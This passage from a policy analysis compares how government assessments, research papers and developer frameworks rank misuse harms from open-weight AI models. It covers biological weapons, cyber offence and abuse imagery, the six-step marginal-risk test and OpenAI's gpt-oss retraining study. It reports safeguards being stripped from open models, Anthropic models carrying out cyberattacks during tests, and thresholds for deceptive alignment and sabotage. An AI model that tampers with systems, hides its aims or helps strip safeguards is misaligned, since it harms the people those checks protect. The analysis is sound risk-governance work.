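This approach uses tools from arms control, but biological weapons are not its central case. One of its two examples, autonomous weapons, is not among the six harm categories. Arms-control tools have limits here, because export controls work on goods that someone has to ship, and a copy of a model's weights can cross a border in minutes.

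SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists influence operations, cyberattacks and weapons development as ways to misuse civilian AI. It says that openly releasing highly capable models could change how countries compete. NTIA had a similar worry about rival states. This reason for restriction depends only on another government making good use of the model, without any crime or accident.

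### Why the two kinds of ranking differ

Biological risk tends to rank higher when the subject is open weights rather than AI in general, and this is partly justified. A government deciding where to send police officers next year should look at how often each harm occurs, but one deciding whether to permit an irreversible release has reason to give more weight to the worst outcome, even if it is unlikely. The Lords committee could therefore put abuse imagery first for immediate action and still consider a catastrophe the better reason to stop a future release.

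The other part is an unintended result of the assessments' scope. They mostly cover large general-purpose models, while the evidence on abuse imagery concerns image generators, many of them small. Assessors include biological tools, which are just as specialised, because a language model could operate them, but they have made no similar exception for apps that turn ordinary photographs into sexual ones.

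The table applies the four-level scale only to harms that a document ties to open weights. No harm scores above 2 (assessed), because these bodies are advisory and none of the documents contains a rule that could stop a release. A dash means the document singles out no harm.

| Assessment | Order or emphasis for AI in general | Clearest tie between open weights and a harm | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
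| UK discussion paper (October 2023) | No ranking; companion assessment puts digital harms first | Biological weapons, through design tools | 1 |
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | Special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | None; no mention of open weights | – |
| Lords committee (February 2024) | Near-term crime and disinformation before catastrophe | None; "dangerous capabilities" in general | – |
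| International AI Safety Report, interim (May 2024) | Biology and chemistry last of four malicious uses | None; no section on open weights | – |
| International AI Safety Report (January 2025) | Biology and chemistry last of four | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber offence, abuse imagery and disinformation | 1 for each |
| AI Security Institute (December 2025) | No ranking | None; a general estimate of the lag | – |
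| International AI Safety Report (February 2026) | Biology and chemistry last of four | Biological weapons, through design tools | 2 |
| NCSC, as reported by RUSI (2026) | Cyber offence only, by remit | Cyber offence | 1 |

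## What do researchers find when they compare the harms side by side?

Researchers who apply the same test to each harm find the best evidence of added risk in abuse imagery and some of the weakest in biology. The case for keeping some models closed relies less on this evidence than on what more capable models might do. The main papers making that case in 2025 and 2026 either named biology together with cyber offence or focused on cyber offence alone.

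### The six-step test

Kapoor and colleagues based their test on threat modelling, the method computer-security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. Anyone who claims that open weights make some kind of misuse worse should do six things:

1. Identify the threat: what the misuse is, who would commit it and with what resources.
2. Describe the existing risk: how much of the harm would occur without open models.
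3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Give evidence of added risk: what open models contribute despite those defences, compared with web search, closed models or another baseline.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the new risk, including with AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The evidence of added risk is the marginal risk defined earlier, H₁ − H₀, and the other steps show what went into that estimate. A researcher who uses closed models as the baseline also has to check how well those models' safeguards work, since users sometimes get past them.

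The test helps explain why the two sides in the biology dispute talked past each other. Gopal and colleagues had identified a threat, while their critics asked how much open models increased the risk.

### Seven studies compared

Kapoor and colleagues chose one study for each of seven kinds of misuse and checked which steps it covered. For biology they chose the Llama 2 experiment by Gopal and colleagues. For cyber offence they chose *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a case for caution that also covers other harms.

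| Misuse | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Evidence of added risk | Ease of new defence | Uncertainty stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Cyber offence | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Disinformation | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Spear phishing | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Voice-cloning scams | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
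| Non-consensual intimate imagery | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Child sexual abuse material | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The biology study missed four steps, more than any other. Gopal and colleagues described the threat clearly but did not examine how an untrained person might fare without a language model. They mentioned some obstacles, such as the small number of people able to assemble an influenza virus, but not controls on raw materials or benchtop machines that make DNA. They also gave no evidence that their proposed liability and insurance rules would work against a well-resourced attacker.

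Only the study of child sexual abuse material covered every step. It established how rare computer-generated material had been on the forums it examined, showed that most of it came from open image generators, and described the weaknesses of the available defences.

These marks describe how complete each study was, not how dangerous the misuse is. A study could earn six marks of "Yes" and still conclude that open weights add no risk. The marks also depend on which study represents each harm. Controlled tests by RAND and OpenAI, published a month before the comparison, would have scored higher on added risk than the Llama 2 experiment because they had a comparison group. Kapoor and colleagues cited those tests in a footnote but did not score them.

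Several of the co-authors worked for organisations with an interest in openness, including Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Open Source Initiative, though they wrote in a personal capacity. These ties, like Open Philanthropy's funding of the biology papers, are a reason to check the work but don't show that it is wrong. The justifications for the scores are public, and on biology they match what other critics found.

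### Flaws in software and sexual images of real people

Kapoor and colleagues also carried out the test themselves on one cyber threat and one kind of abuse imagery, with opposite results.

The cyber threat was automated discovery of software flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails. Defenders use the same tools, protect systems in layers so that one flaw is not enough to breach them, and pay outsiders to report flaws. The team knew of no evidence that criminals had automated this search with open models.

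Closed models did not offer a clear advantage either. A request to find flaws in code looks much the same whether it comes from the code's owner or from someone who stole it, so a provider that monitors its users may not recognise misuse. Kapoor and colleagues gave the same faulty code to ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2, and both spotted the flaw. They judged the added risk to be low because defenders could also use these models.

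In making that judgement, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper described leading closed models as "very superhumanly good" at finding flaws and carrying out persistent attacks. He thought an open model with the same cyber abilities might appear by around Christmas 2026. If he is right, the low rating from 2024 is out of date, although defenders have also gained from this progress.

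The imagery case concerned sexual pictures of real people, altered without their consent. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable added risk but little reason to think that withholding models would reduce it. Image generators can run on a phone or a laptop, and making future ones safer would not affect the copies people already have. They recommended acting against models specially adapted to make such images, and against the sites and accounts that spread them.

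A harm can therefore have a large marginal risk and still be a weak reason to withhold the next model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their test is not enough to decide on a release, because it does not compare the risks with the benefits of openness. They also left out loss of control, which they treated as speculative.

### The case for keeping some models closed

Seger and colleagues, many of them from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, argue that some highly capable models should not be released openly. Their case rests on several harms, including disinformation on social media, spear phishing, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and biological weapons.

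Kapoor and colleagues found Seger and colleagues' argument about cyber risk thin. It described the creation of malware in very broad terms, did not identify the likely attackers, and gave no evidence that open models had contributed to an attack. But the argument concerns highly capable models, so a lack of incidents involving weaker ones does not refute it. Without such incidents, Seger and colleagues need another reason to think that attackers will gain a lot and that defenders will gain less. They acknowledged that the balance between those gains was uncertain.

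Seger and colleagues also considered staged release and other ways to achieve the goals of open source. These alternatives matter because the evidence needed to justify withholding a model depends on what people lose if it stays closed. If outside researchers can study a model through special access, even modest evidence of danger might be enough. If users need the weights themselves, as a hospital does when it cannot send its records elsewhere, the evidence should be stronger. The six-step test does not compare open release with these alternatives.

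Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues had examined the drawbacks of restrictions in a policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023). According to Kapoor and colleagues, in the brief they warned that open developers would struggle to obey strict rules on liability or watermarking (marking AI-made content so that software can recognise it), because such developers have little control over downloaded copies.

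A rule that made developers responsible for everything users do would cover a phishing email as well as a pandemic. Some advocates of restriction would defend such a rule on the grounds that a developer who cannot prevent misuse should not publish. To be a rule about biological risk, though, it would have to name that harm or set a minimum scale of damage, as Gopal and colleagues did when they proposed liability only for catastrophes. The brief and the six-step test count as one line of argument rather than two, since nine of the brief's ten authors worked on both.

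### Near-term and long-term risk

Eiras and colleagues (2024), in *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, sort risks by the stage of the technology. In the near term, people explore AI that is much like today's. In the mid-term, they adopt it widely and developers keep scaling it up at the current pace. The long term begins when technical advances bring much greater capabilities.

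Eiras and colleagues argue for responsible open-sourcing in the near and mid-term. They point to ordinary software, where more than 60% of websites run on open-source servers such as Apache and Nginx. A longer version, *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024), compares open models with closed ones and with the risks of existing technology, and places any dramatic change in capability in the long-term stage. Eiras and colleagues usually take "open source" to mean that the developer releases the data as well as the weights, so they are defending a broader kind of release than open weights.

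The division suits the biological argument, because most of that argument concerns abilities that models may gain later. Someone could agree with Eiras and colleagues about the near term and still want to withhold a future model that could guide a novice through making a virus.

But the stages depend on capabilities rather than dates, so people can disagree about which stage has arrived. A model that finds software flaws better than any human expert might be the result of scaling at the current pace, or the dramatic change that ends the mid-term. The argument for openness covers only the first case. Deciding which case applies requires measuring what the model can do and what it adds, which the six-step test was designed to do.

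### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers open advanced models only when there is credible evidence that people can manage the risks. A developer would have to show that a release is safe enough, whereas the six-step test puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the release adds risk. Most models could stay open, but for frontier models above a safety threshold, the paper suggests giving the weights only to approved researchers, much as UK Biobank does with health data.

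Özcan and colleagues cite both new pathogens and automated cyberattacks, and their argument does not rest on either alone. On biology, they compare expert reports from the US National Academies and RAND, which agreed on the main facts but differed in urgency. The National Academies focused on biological design tools and found that these could not yet produce a pandemic-level pathogen by themselves. RAND focused on language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert-level performance in biology. Both found that making a biological weapon still took substantial expertise. A government could read the National Academies as advising continued monitoring and RAND as advising prevention, so even the conclusion about biological risk depends on which software the experts examined.

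The same team compares Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic flagged for its possible help with CBRN weapons, with DeepSeek's open-weight R1, which scored higher on general benchmarks in July 2025. The comparison shows how little one developer's caution achieves when another publishes a comparable model. R1 was not necessarily as dangerous, since general benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, and Özcan and colleagues admitted that the two measures did not match exactly.

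De Gregorio (2025) treats cyber offence as the central harm in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*. His main evidence is that R1 answered more than 90% of questions correctly on a test of offensive cyber knowledge from MITRE, a US research organisation. He also describes how criminals could use open models to write malware, personalise phishing and disguise malicious code.

This evidence has the same weakness as the early work on biology. A multiple-choice score measures what a model knows, not how much it adds to the phishing kits and ransomware services that criminals can already buy. De Gregorio acknowledges the limits of such tests and wants regulators to control specific dangerous capabilities rather than whole models. That would be more proportionate than a general ban, but it is hard to do with open weights. He suggests leaving most of a model open and locking its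 most sensitive parts, which he concedes is technically challenging. He also describes how easily users remove safeguards, which suggests that they might restore a missing capability too.

The most recent comparison comes from Harvard's Belfer Center. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) imagine that a major attack has already happened and ask which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might have led to it. They consider cyber, biological and chemical attacks and end with nine falsifiable predictions. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that an event counts as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Because the study covers only terrorism on that scale, it leaves out abuse imagery and everyday fraud.

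Casper expects the attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. Those two groups cover every model except well-protected closed ones, so an attack that fitted the prediction might be weak evidence about open weights in particular. He considers the evidence much firmer for cyberattacks than for biological and chemical attacks, which he sees as more uncertain because there is less open research and there has been no major incident so far. His best example is an attack in India in which people had consulted models about making substances such as ricin, a toxin. Nobody knows how much a model could help at its most capable.

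Evidence about how terrorists use AI points to less dramatic harms. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies propaganda and recruitment as likely to be among the most important uses, with effects that build gradually. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, who described using major AI systems to make bombs more lethal and to learn from failed attacks. Help with conventional weapons is not one of the six harm categories and seldom comes up in the debate about open weights.

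### Biological misuse through the six steps

If a developer were about to publish a language model that scores as well on biology tests as the leading closed models, the evidence available in late 2026 would be stronger on some of the six questions than on others.

Defining the threat requires choosing an attacker, such as a small group without laboratory training that downloads the model, removes its safeguards and tries to make a known virus. Choosing novices already affects the result, because the people in Anthropic's five cases were working scientists. Anyone who thinks trained people are the main danger needs different evidence for the remaining steps.

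The existing risk is hard to estimate because no such group has caused a pandemic, so analysts have no past incidents from which to calculate a rate. They have to guess how many groups would try, and that number may change. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) concludes that more frequent conflict would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, particularly biological terrorism.

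Existing defences against biological attacks include the difficulty of laboratory work, controls on materials, screening of DNA orders and people's immunity to familiar viruses, but it is harder to say how often these would stop a determined group.

The best evidence on added risk is the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which pooled its results and estimated that a language model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial compared a model with the web, but the test for added risk also requires a comparison with closed models. Casper believes that developers who use every available safeguard can make a closed model very secure against consistent misuse. If so, nearly all of an unprotected open model's uplift is added risk. But the group might also be able to download an older open model, in which case the new release adds only its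 improvement over that one.

Safety scores do not show which baseline is right. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism tested more than 130 models and found that open and closed ones, as released, scored similarly at refusing requests related to attacks. Versions with their safeguards removed failed every time, and one Meta model's score fell from 97 out of 100 to about 3. Open and closed models therefore differ in how easily people can remove the refusals. The test did not measure whether anyone could act on the models' answers.

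New defences might include stricter DNA screening and removing dangerous research from the training data. Casper warns of a trade-off, because a model that can help with legitimate virology can probably help with harmful virology too. Defences that arrive late are also less useful against open-weight models, because the developer cannot withdraw the weights in the meantime.

The last step is to state the assumptions, and a simple formula makes them visible:

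added deaths per year = N × p × (r − 1) × D.

N is the number of serious attempts a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model, r is the factor by which the model multiplies that chance, and D is the number of deaths from a successful attempt. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is one attempt a year, the chance of success is 1 in 10,000, and a success kills 10 million people. If r is 1.4, the trial's estimate, the release adds an average of 400 deaths a year. It adds 1,620 at the top of the trial's range and prevents 260 at the bottom, where the model misleads attackers more than it helps them.

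An analyst who puts the chance of success at 1 in a million gets 4 deaths rather than 400. The trial also measured individual laboratory tasks, so applying its result to a complete attack requires another assumption. The evidence limits only r, and only loosely. The other inputs are judgements about how many people would try, how likely they are to succeed and how bad the outcome would be.

### Can the test detect a rare catastrophe?

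Advocates of restriction object that looking for observed harm favours the kinds of misuse that happen often, because a one-off catastrophe leaves no evidence until it is too late. Özcan and colleagues argue that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear harm could be a serious mistake. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that many risks from frontier AI are unanticipated as well as unobserved, so analysts cannot list the events whose probabilities they would need to estimate. Kapoor and colleagues concede that their test does not cover risks nobody has thought of.

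Experiments can count as evidence under this test, even if no disaster has occurred. Kapoor and colleagues also allow for speculative threats if researchers explain why their results would apply more widely. Analysts can also divide a rare event into parts. For each type of cyberattack, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates how many attackers there are, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. Experts then estimate how AI changes these numbers. The formula for biological misuse works the same way.

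This is only a partial reply, because experiments cannot measure very small probabilities. If none of 77 volunteers completed a task, the true success rate could still be almost 4%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 volunteers. Experts therefore have to guess at such small probabilities, and breaking a guess into four smaller ones does not make it reliable.

It is true that the absence of recorded harm is weaker evidence of safety for pandemics than for phishing, where a serious increase should show up in thousands of cases. But this is not a reason to put biology ahead of other possible catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, groups cyber operations, bioengineering and strategic manipulation together as low-probability, high-impact risks. Unanticipated dangers are a reason for caution about any highly capable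 model, whatever its biology tests show, but they are an even weaker argument for focusing on biology, since people have been anticipating biological attacks for years.

### The comparisons on the four-level scale

No harm scores above 2 (assessed). Özcan and colleagues and De Gregorio want limits on dangerous models or capabilities but leave others to set those limits. Seger and colleagues get a 1 for cyber offence because they describe the threat but give no evidence that open models had contributed to it. The papers by Eiras and colleagues and the brief by Bommasani and colleagues are not in the table because the arguments taken from them concern timing and legal duties rather than a particular harm.

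| Work | Harm that carries the argument | Level of that harm | Place of biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seger and colleagues (2023) | None alone; cyber offence is one of several | 1 | One of several harms |
| Kapoor and colleagues (2024) | Abuse imagery, as the clearest added risk | 2 | Assessed, with no evidence of added risk found |
| Özcan and colleagues (2025) | Biological weapons and cyber offence together | 2 for biology, 1 for cyber | Shares first place |
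| De Gregorio (2025) | Cyber offence | 2 | Outside the paper's subject |
| Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) | Cyber, biological and chemical attacks together | 2 | Shares first place, with weaker evidence than cyber offence |

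## Which harms can stop a release under the developers' own rules?

Most of the rules that can stop a release are the developers' own. Since 2023 the leading AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities the companies test for and what they will do if a model has them. The latest frameworks of nine developers all cover biological weapons, and eight of the nine set thresholds for cyber offence. None sets a threshold for abuse imagery. Most of these rules apply to both open and closed releases, and few mention weights.

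### OpenAI's four categories

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four kinds of catastrophic risk: cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, persuasion, and model autonomy. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in every category, before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if every rating with safeguards was medium or below. For an open-weight model, the ratings with and without safeguards should be nearly the same, since users can remove the safeguards.

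OpenAI called the levels speculative. They put the line between release and no release roughly here:

| Category | Medium (OpenAI could release the model) | High (it could not) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes attackers much faster at key tasks, for example saving more than half their time | Develops high-value attacks on well-defended systems without human help |
| CBRN | Helps existing experts create a known threat | Helps anyone with basic training create a threat, or helps an expert develop a new one |
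| Persuasion | Is as persuasive as typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece | Is as persuasive as a person who can change opinion across a country |
| Autonomy | Completes varied chains of tasks and acquires resources | Does new machine-learning work that is a significant step towards improving itself |

These rules do cover fraud. OpenAI wrote that a model rated medium for persuasion would significantly aid typical scams and spear phishing, but its rules allowed it to release a model at that level. Persuasion could block a release only if the model threatened a country's elections.

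### The revision of April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut the list to three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk now had to meet five criteria:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable path from the model's ability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the danger.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
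4. Net new: nobody could have caused the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can prevent it from following.

OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It would address them by banning the use of its products for political manipulation and by investigating misuse. The claim about severity is hard to reconcile with the 2023 framework, which described the highest level of persuasion as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states", since the harm from such a weapon would surely be severe. A better argument would have been that persuasion is difficult to measure and usually works slowly.

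OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons shows that measurement matters as well as severity. A nuclear attack would easily meet the company's definition of severe harm, yet it moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research subjects. It reasoned partly that the physical barriers are high, and partly that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It moved two aspects of autonomy, long unsupervised operation and self-replication, to the same list because it did not think it understood those threats well enough yet.

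Even within the "biological and chemical" category, OpenAI gives priority to biological tests because biological weapons could do more damage, and it uses the results as the indicator for the whole category. A model could therefore reach the "chemical" threshold without much evidence about chemistry.

### OpenAI's rules in 2026

Manipulation reappeared in May 2026 in a different OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. The framework covers cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI defined capability tiers for every category except manipulation. It called its approach to manipulation exploratory and said that monitoring after release might work better than testing before it. Developers can't do that monitoring once a model's weights are open, so an open model could be released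 with no check on manipulation before or after release.

OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. By August it was rewriting that too, because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the rewrite to Astra, a closed model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* later placed Astra at the critical level for cyber offence, the first model to reach that level. OpenAI has also begun asking for stronger evidence, throughout training, that a model behaves as intended. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

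### Anthropic and cyber offence

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, of September 2023, had a general misuse threshold that applied to any model that would substantially increase the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe. Anthropic started with tests for biological weapons and planned to work with cyber experts afterwards. It also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts.

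The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy replaced the general threshold with specific ones for CBRN weapons and automated AI research. It listed cyber operations among the abilities that needed more investigation. In March 2025 the company added a CBRN threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026).

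Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in February 2026 and has four thresholds:

- helping people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe;
- helping stronger groups, such as teams backed by experts, to do far more damage than COVID-19 did;
- an opportunity for the AI itself to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely;
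- automating or dramatically speeding up research in fields such as AI, energy and weapons development.

Half of the thresholds on Anthropic's list concern biological and chemical weapons, and none is specific to cyber offence. Those two weapons thresholds are also the ones for which Anthropic promises to keep filters and access controls on what users can get from a model. But its promises as a whole are weaker than in 2023. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if careful developers pause and careless ones don't, the careless ones will set the pace of development.

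The omission of cyber offence became more noticeable as the models improved. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first language model able to find large numbers of severe software flaws automatically, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Four months later, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report that covered misaligned AI, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons, but not cyberattacks as a main danger in their own right. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found this odd "even now", but understood the argument that a cyberattack may not be catastrophic enough by itself.

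Cyber offence entered the report through a different risk category. Anthropic rated the risk of its models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions as very low in February and as low in August. SiliconANGLE reports that it raised the rating because its models had carried out cyberattacks during tests. Anthropic therefore treated these break-ins as evidence about loss of control, so a count of its official categories would understate the role of hacking in its assessment.

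Anthropic also revised its threshold for new biological weapons in May 2026, and thezvi objects that the new wording covers only a model's ability to substitute for scarce human experts. A model could also help people develop these weapons in other ways, though substituting for experts may be the most likely danger.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. The threshold covers models that someone could use to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes situations. The May 2024 version of the framework had thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The February 2025 version widened biosecurity to CBRN and added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides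 aims that its developers would not accept.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 is more directly relevant to open weights, because Meta was then publishing the weights of its Llama models. It covers only two domains: cybersecurity, and chemical and biological weapons. Meta will not release a model that would significantly help someone carry out one of the listed catastrophes, and it will stop developing a model that would make such a catastrophe possible when nothing else did. The list is slightly broader than the two headings suggest, because one of the cybersecurity scenarios is scams on a scale that causes widespread economic damage.

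The other frameworks, all from 2025, follow a similar pattern. Microsoft's covers CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. Amazon's covers CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. xAI's covers loss of control and malicious use, mainly biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Nvidia's includes CBRN weapons, cyber offence, persuasion and, unusually, large-scale unlawful discrimination. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, written with the consultancy Concordia AI, sets red lines for cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

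### Did the lists narrow?

OpenAI's list narrowed in April 2025, when the company removed persuasion and downgraded nuclear weapons and parts of autonomy to research categories. OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in its legal document, though without a threshold. Anthropic's list narrowed only partly. Its general misuse threshold would once have covered a catastrophic cyberattack, but Anthropic also added sabotage and a second level of chemical and biological danger. Google DeepMind's list grew.

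Biology stayed on every list throughout. But the lists are not independent judgements, because the companies read one another's work. OpenAI says Meta's framework partly inspired its five criteria. The nine developers' agreement on biology is therefore weaker evidence than nine separate risk assessments would be.

Abuse imagery and everyday fraud were never thresholds on these lists. Companies deal with both mainly through usage policies, which restrict what customers may do. Anthropic says that its scaling policy covers catastrophic risks, and that its Usage Policy and its research on social effects address other concerns.

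A developer cannot enforce a usage policy on a model with open weights, and licence terms like BLOOM's don't prevent breaches. Open models therefore have less protection than closed ones against harms that the safety framework doesn't cover.

### What the rules say about weights

OpenAI's 2025 framework has two provisions about publishing weights. Releasing the weights of an existing model calls for a new review if the old safety reports no longer apply. And if OpenAI intends to publish a model's weights, it should test what the model can do after further training, since users will be able to train it. Both provisions change how OpenAI tests a model, but neither adds to the harms that can stop a release.

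Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (models that have had further training). "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote, though he was glad overall to see the framework updated. His complaint has less force for open models, because OpenAI kept the testing requirement for them.

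The general rules can still be much harder to meet for an open model than for a closed one. A model reaches the high threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI may release such a model if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and it suggests three kinds: refusals that are hard to get around, monitoring of users, and access only for trusted people. An open release rules out monitoring and restricted access, and users can train away the refusals. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed model, as high in biology in July 2025 and released it with protections. An open model with the same ability would have had no obvious way to qualify for release.

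OpenAI's separate clause on marginal risk may allow an exception. OpenAI measures the help a model gives against the tools available in 2021, so a model can cross the threshold even if it adds nothing to what a rival already offers. Under the clause, if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition would be difficult to meet with open weights, because users can strip the refusals from both models.

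Anthropic's policy treats model weights as something to protect from theft. For each of the two weapons thresholds, it recommends that developers make a strong case that neither ordinary use nor stolen weights would significantly increase the risk of catastrophe. Publishing the weights would give everyone the access a thief would gain, so a developer that followed this recommendation could hardly publish a model above either threshold. The recommendation does not mention open release, however.

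### gpt-oss as a worked case

OpenAI had to apply its rules to an open-weight model when it prepared gpt-oss for release in August 2025. OpenAI says it retrained the larger of the two gpt-oss models as a hostile user might, to make it as capable as possible in biology and then in cyber offence, and tested the results. It assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. This was a much more demanding test than Gopal and colleagues' Llama 2 experiment, which cost about $220. OpenAI left out the third tracked category, self-improvement, because the model was not close to the high threshold and a little more training was unlikely to take it there.

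In biology, the retrained model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 below the high threshold. In outside tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's open-weight R1. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Part of its improvement came from no longer refusing to answer.

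On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released, but on one new troubleshooting test gpt-oss did significantly better than the other open models. The retraining made little difference in cyber offence. Every version of gpt-oss did worse there than o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available but would not significantly advance the frontier. It said these findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights. Biology was the only domain where OpenAI found any added capability, so biological risk came closest to being a reason against release.

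OpenAI did not retrain the rival open models in the same way, so its comparison probably underestimated what they could do and overstated what gpt-oss added. But OpenAI also used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss. The biology tests mostly measured harmless stand-ins for steps in making a weapon, not whether anyone could carry out those steps.

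The study also raises doubts about filtering training data, a safeguard that would survive release. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology material in the model's training data without substantially affecting its biology scores. A stricter filter might do more.

OpenAI warned that a series of releases, each adding only a little, could eventually take open models past the high threshold. It expected that even small open models might cross it if progress continued at a similar pace, and said that safe releases would then need new methods.

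### Why the lists are short

Developers have a reasonable case for keeping these lists short. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get proportionate attention, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. Anthropic wants its policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important rather than expand to cover all the company's obligations. A threshold also needs a test, so a list of twenty harms without good tests would probably hold back fewer dangerous models than a list of three with them.

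This case is strongest for a closed service, where a usage policy and monitoring can address harms the list leaves out. For open weights, the release decision is the developer's last real chance to prevent misuse, so leaving a harm off the list means accepting whatever risk the release adds. That might be the right choice, but it is a bigger one than the phrase "other policies" suggests.

thezvi makes a different criticism, that a company which names a few threats may come to treat them as the only ones that matter. The commentator also expects developers to change a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it crosses none. Both habits may lead to sensible decisions, but they make the written lists a less reliable guide to what would stop a release.

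### The frameworks on the four-level scale

A threshold that applies to every kind of release scores 3 (blocking), even if the rules don't mention model weights. Persuasion and manipulation count as disinformation here, and autonomy, sabotage and self-improvement count as loss of control. Anthropic's 2023 policy gets a 3 for cyber offence because of its general misuse threshold. Its 2026 policy gets a 3 for loss of control, even though some of its commitments depend on what competitors do. Meta's 3 for fraud comes from a single scenario that would not cover ordinary scams. The gpt-oss study is a set of tests rather than rules, so it cannot score above 2.

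| Developer and version | Biological weapons | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Disinformation | Fraud or harassment | Abuse imagery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | – |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | – | – |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss study, August 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1 | – | – | – |
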